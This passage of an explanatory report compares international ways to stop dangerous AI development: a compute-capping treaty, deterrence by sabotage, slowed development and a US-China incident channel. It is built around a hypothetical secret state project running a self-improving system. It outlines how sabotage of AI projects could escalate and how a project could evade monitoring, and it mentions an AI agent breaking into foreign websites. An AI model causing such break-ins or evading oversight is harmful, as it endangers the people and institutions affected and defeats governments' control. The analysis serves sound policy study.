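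As a compromise, an independent host could store one spare copy of the weights and be required to keep the model available to the other institutions if the developer withdrew it. If both copies faced the same risk, the chance of at least one being stolen would be a little under 10 per cent a year. The developer could no longer cut off the other institutions alone, but could still build a better successor and withhold it.

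## Agreements between states to halt or deter dangerous development

A government can shut down only the systems it can reach. A copy of the weights may be running abroad, and the operator may be a foreign government that controls its own police, courts and power companies. A domestic shutdown law cannot stop such an operator.

A country that restrains only its own developers also gives up its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

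States could agree to halt dangerous development, threaten to sabotage it, or slow it down and keep talking to each other. To compare these approaches, suppose a government secretly runs a self-improving system inside a mountain, with armed guards and its own power supply, and plans to use it to dominate its rivals. Other governments would have to notice the project in time and stop it without starting a war.

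### An agreed halt

Scher and his co-authors on MIRI's Technical Governance Team have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They think learning how might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them.

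The draft limits how many calculations anyone may use to train a model. It also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second.

| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
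| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Less than about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | About a week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than two years |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

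To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips and then track new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors inside the data centres, with physical access to the chips, would check whether the owners were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

#### When training needs fewer chips

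A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in three years 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

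The draft treaty therefore bans both large training runs and research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview those people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check the permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

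These checks would work less well against the project in the mountain. If its AI system does the research, the government needs few human scientists, so there are fewer people to interview and fewer who might talk.

#### Finding the mountain

The treaty would help most before the facility opened. At present, a government that builds a secret data centre breaks no treaty of this kind. Under the draft, an unregistered room with 17 H100 chips would be a violation, so other countries would only have to prove that the chips were there, not what the system was doing. Intelligence agencies could also look for a large project's builders, cooling equipment and waste heat.

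Any estimate of how soon they would find it is a guess. If they had a 10 per cent chance each month, they would have a 72 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If the efficiency of the system's software doubled every eleven days, as Davidson and Houlden's estimate implies, it would increase more than sixfold in the first month.

A state that makes its own chips could set some aside before anyone counted them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he believes it is many years behind. A treaty would be easier to verify while most of the world's AI chips still come from a few companies.

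Once treaty members suspected that the mountain hid a project, they could demand an inspection. An innocent government could clear itself by letting the inspectors in, and a refusal would strengthen the suspicion. The other members could then impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project. But sanctions take time to hurt, and a government that expects to dominate its rivals within months may not care about them.

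Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secret state projects are one of the main ways the treaty could fail, and that a country that broke it could move fast because the chips would still exist. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else far more time. The draft doesn't require this because people would lose the AI they already use.

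The treaty also has to come early, because the draft controls training and is based on the assumption that nobody has yet built a dangerous system. If the system in the mountain can already do AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a mixed precedent. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the treaty they propose would need a better record.

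### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can deter each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power knows that if it tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project, so it has less reason to try. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist and does not call for attacks. It contrasts MAIM with proposals to win a monopoly on superintelligence or to have one actor destroy the world's AI chips.

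Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting a rival's model, and eventually to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. They cite as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The Iranian and North Korean cases show that states can sabotage a dangerous project without a full-scale war. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, so sabotage may only delay a determined government.

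Barnett and Scher add that deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. The mountain meets neither condition. Its owner won't be deterred if he expects nobody to find it, and if the system has no outside connection, a cyberattack may need a spy or a corrupted supplier. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on AI projects being vulnerable, but a government that has read it can build further underground.

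A central objection to mutual deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that it would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, because rivals could then threaten only ballistic attacks. Better surveillance might also make it harder to get saboteurs inside the projects. Even so, the paper finds that mutual deterrence has one clear advantage over a race, which is that it slows both sides down.

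Escalating in steps also takes time. If a rival tries three forms of sabotage in turn and needs two weeks to carry out and assess each one, the process takes six weeks. In that time, a system whose software efficiency doubles every four months becomes about 27 per cent more efficient, while one whose efficiency doubles every eleven days becomes about 14 times as efficient. Skipping the milder steps would save time but raise the risk of war.

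#### Attacking the wrong site

Suppose intelligence agencies watch 100 guarded data centres, one of which contains the secret project. Their methods have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the real one, but would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, or about five sites on average. Any flagged site would then have only about a 15 per cent chance of containing the project, so an agency that bombed it would probably hit something else, such as a weather centre or an ordinary military computer.

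A government could reduce the danger by starting with reversible sabotage, such as interrupting the site's power. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that careful management could keep deterrence from escalating. But the target cannot know what will come next, and a nuclear power that loses contact with a military site may fear a larger attack. Inspections would help much more, because a mistaken inspection harms nobody. Deterrence would therefore be safer if it were combined with some of the treaty's monitoring than if it replaced that monitoring.

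Deterrence also depends on what the leader fears. An official who expects to lose an expensive building may give up the project, but a leader who thinks he will be unbeatable in three months, and will lose power otherwise, may hurry.

### Slower development and a crisis channel

A more modest aim is to slow development enough for safety work and government to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, sets out three steps towards this. The first is his promise to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic. The other two, which a company cannot take alone, are for companies to coordinate how fast they advance and for countries to cooperate.

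A slower pace would give officials more time to prepare, but it would also help anyone who cheated. Suppose the leading companies are six months ahead of the secret project in the mountain, and software on both sides doubles in efficiency every four months. If the companies slow to one doubling a year while the project keeps its pace, the project catches up in nine months. An agreement to slow down would therefore need some of the same monitoring as a halt, although the companies could speed up again if they discovered the cheating.

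The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. They held their first dialogue on it in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

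#### What November produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry wrote that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

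A firm rule of this kind might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. It would not restrain a malicious government, because a human would be involved in its attack and approve it. It also wouldn't cover improving an AI system inside a mountain, which isn't a military operation.

Chinese and US officials were to hold a separate AI dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether they did, or what came of it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天, listed the planned subjects as a shared definition of major risk, and rules on which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

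The evidence of progress between the armed forces is firmer. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

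#### What the channel could do

The channel seems best suited to accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Without reports from companies, a government may have nothing to pass on. A hotline between governments would not have helped during the 29 days that OpenAI waited before telling Australia about the Medicare break-in.

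A quick call between Beijing and Washington could prevent a serious misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that a break-in was not a deliberate attack. This matters because participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise who blamed China for an AI attack treated it as an act of war.

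The government with the mountain would not use the channel to report its own project. A rival that found the project could use the channel to demand an explanation before resorting to sanctions or sabotage. This would give an innocent government a chance to correct a mistake, but a guilty one could claim that an attack was an accident, promise to investigate and gain several more weeks. The rival would have reason to believe such a claim only if the government backed it with something the rival could check, such as proof that the system had stopped or a visit by inspectors.

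The channel would require much less from the two governments than a treaty, so it is much more likely to happen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report in which he says both leaders want regulations, but he has also declared that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and an incident channel could be one of these.

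### Who would control the enforcers

An organisation able to find every large group of AI chips and stop any project could abuse that ability. Its members might shut down other countries' research while protecting their own, or use the monitoring of scientists to harass political opponents. Inspectors would learn where each country keeps its most valuable computers, information that a saboteur would need. A government might refuse inspections for this reason even if it had no banned project to hide.

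Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but think that staying on the current course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. A halt would prevent this and leave time to create better institutions. To limit abuse, they suggest sharing control among countries, defining the authorities' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

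Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would accept the monitoring long before gaining much protection from it. The plan would also face particular difficulty if the mountain were in China or the United States, because the Executive Council would begin with two members and the suspect would hold half the seats on the body responsible for stopping it.

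The draft partly deals with this by supporting each country's own efforts to verify that the other is complying, so neither would depend on the council to find a secret project. But stopping the project would require one council member to act against the other, with sanctions or sabotage, and the risk of war would be much the same as under deterrence. A larger council could isolate a guilty member more convincingly, but it would take longer to agree that the member was guilty.
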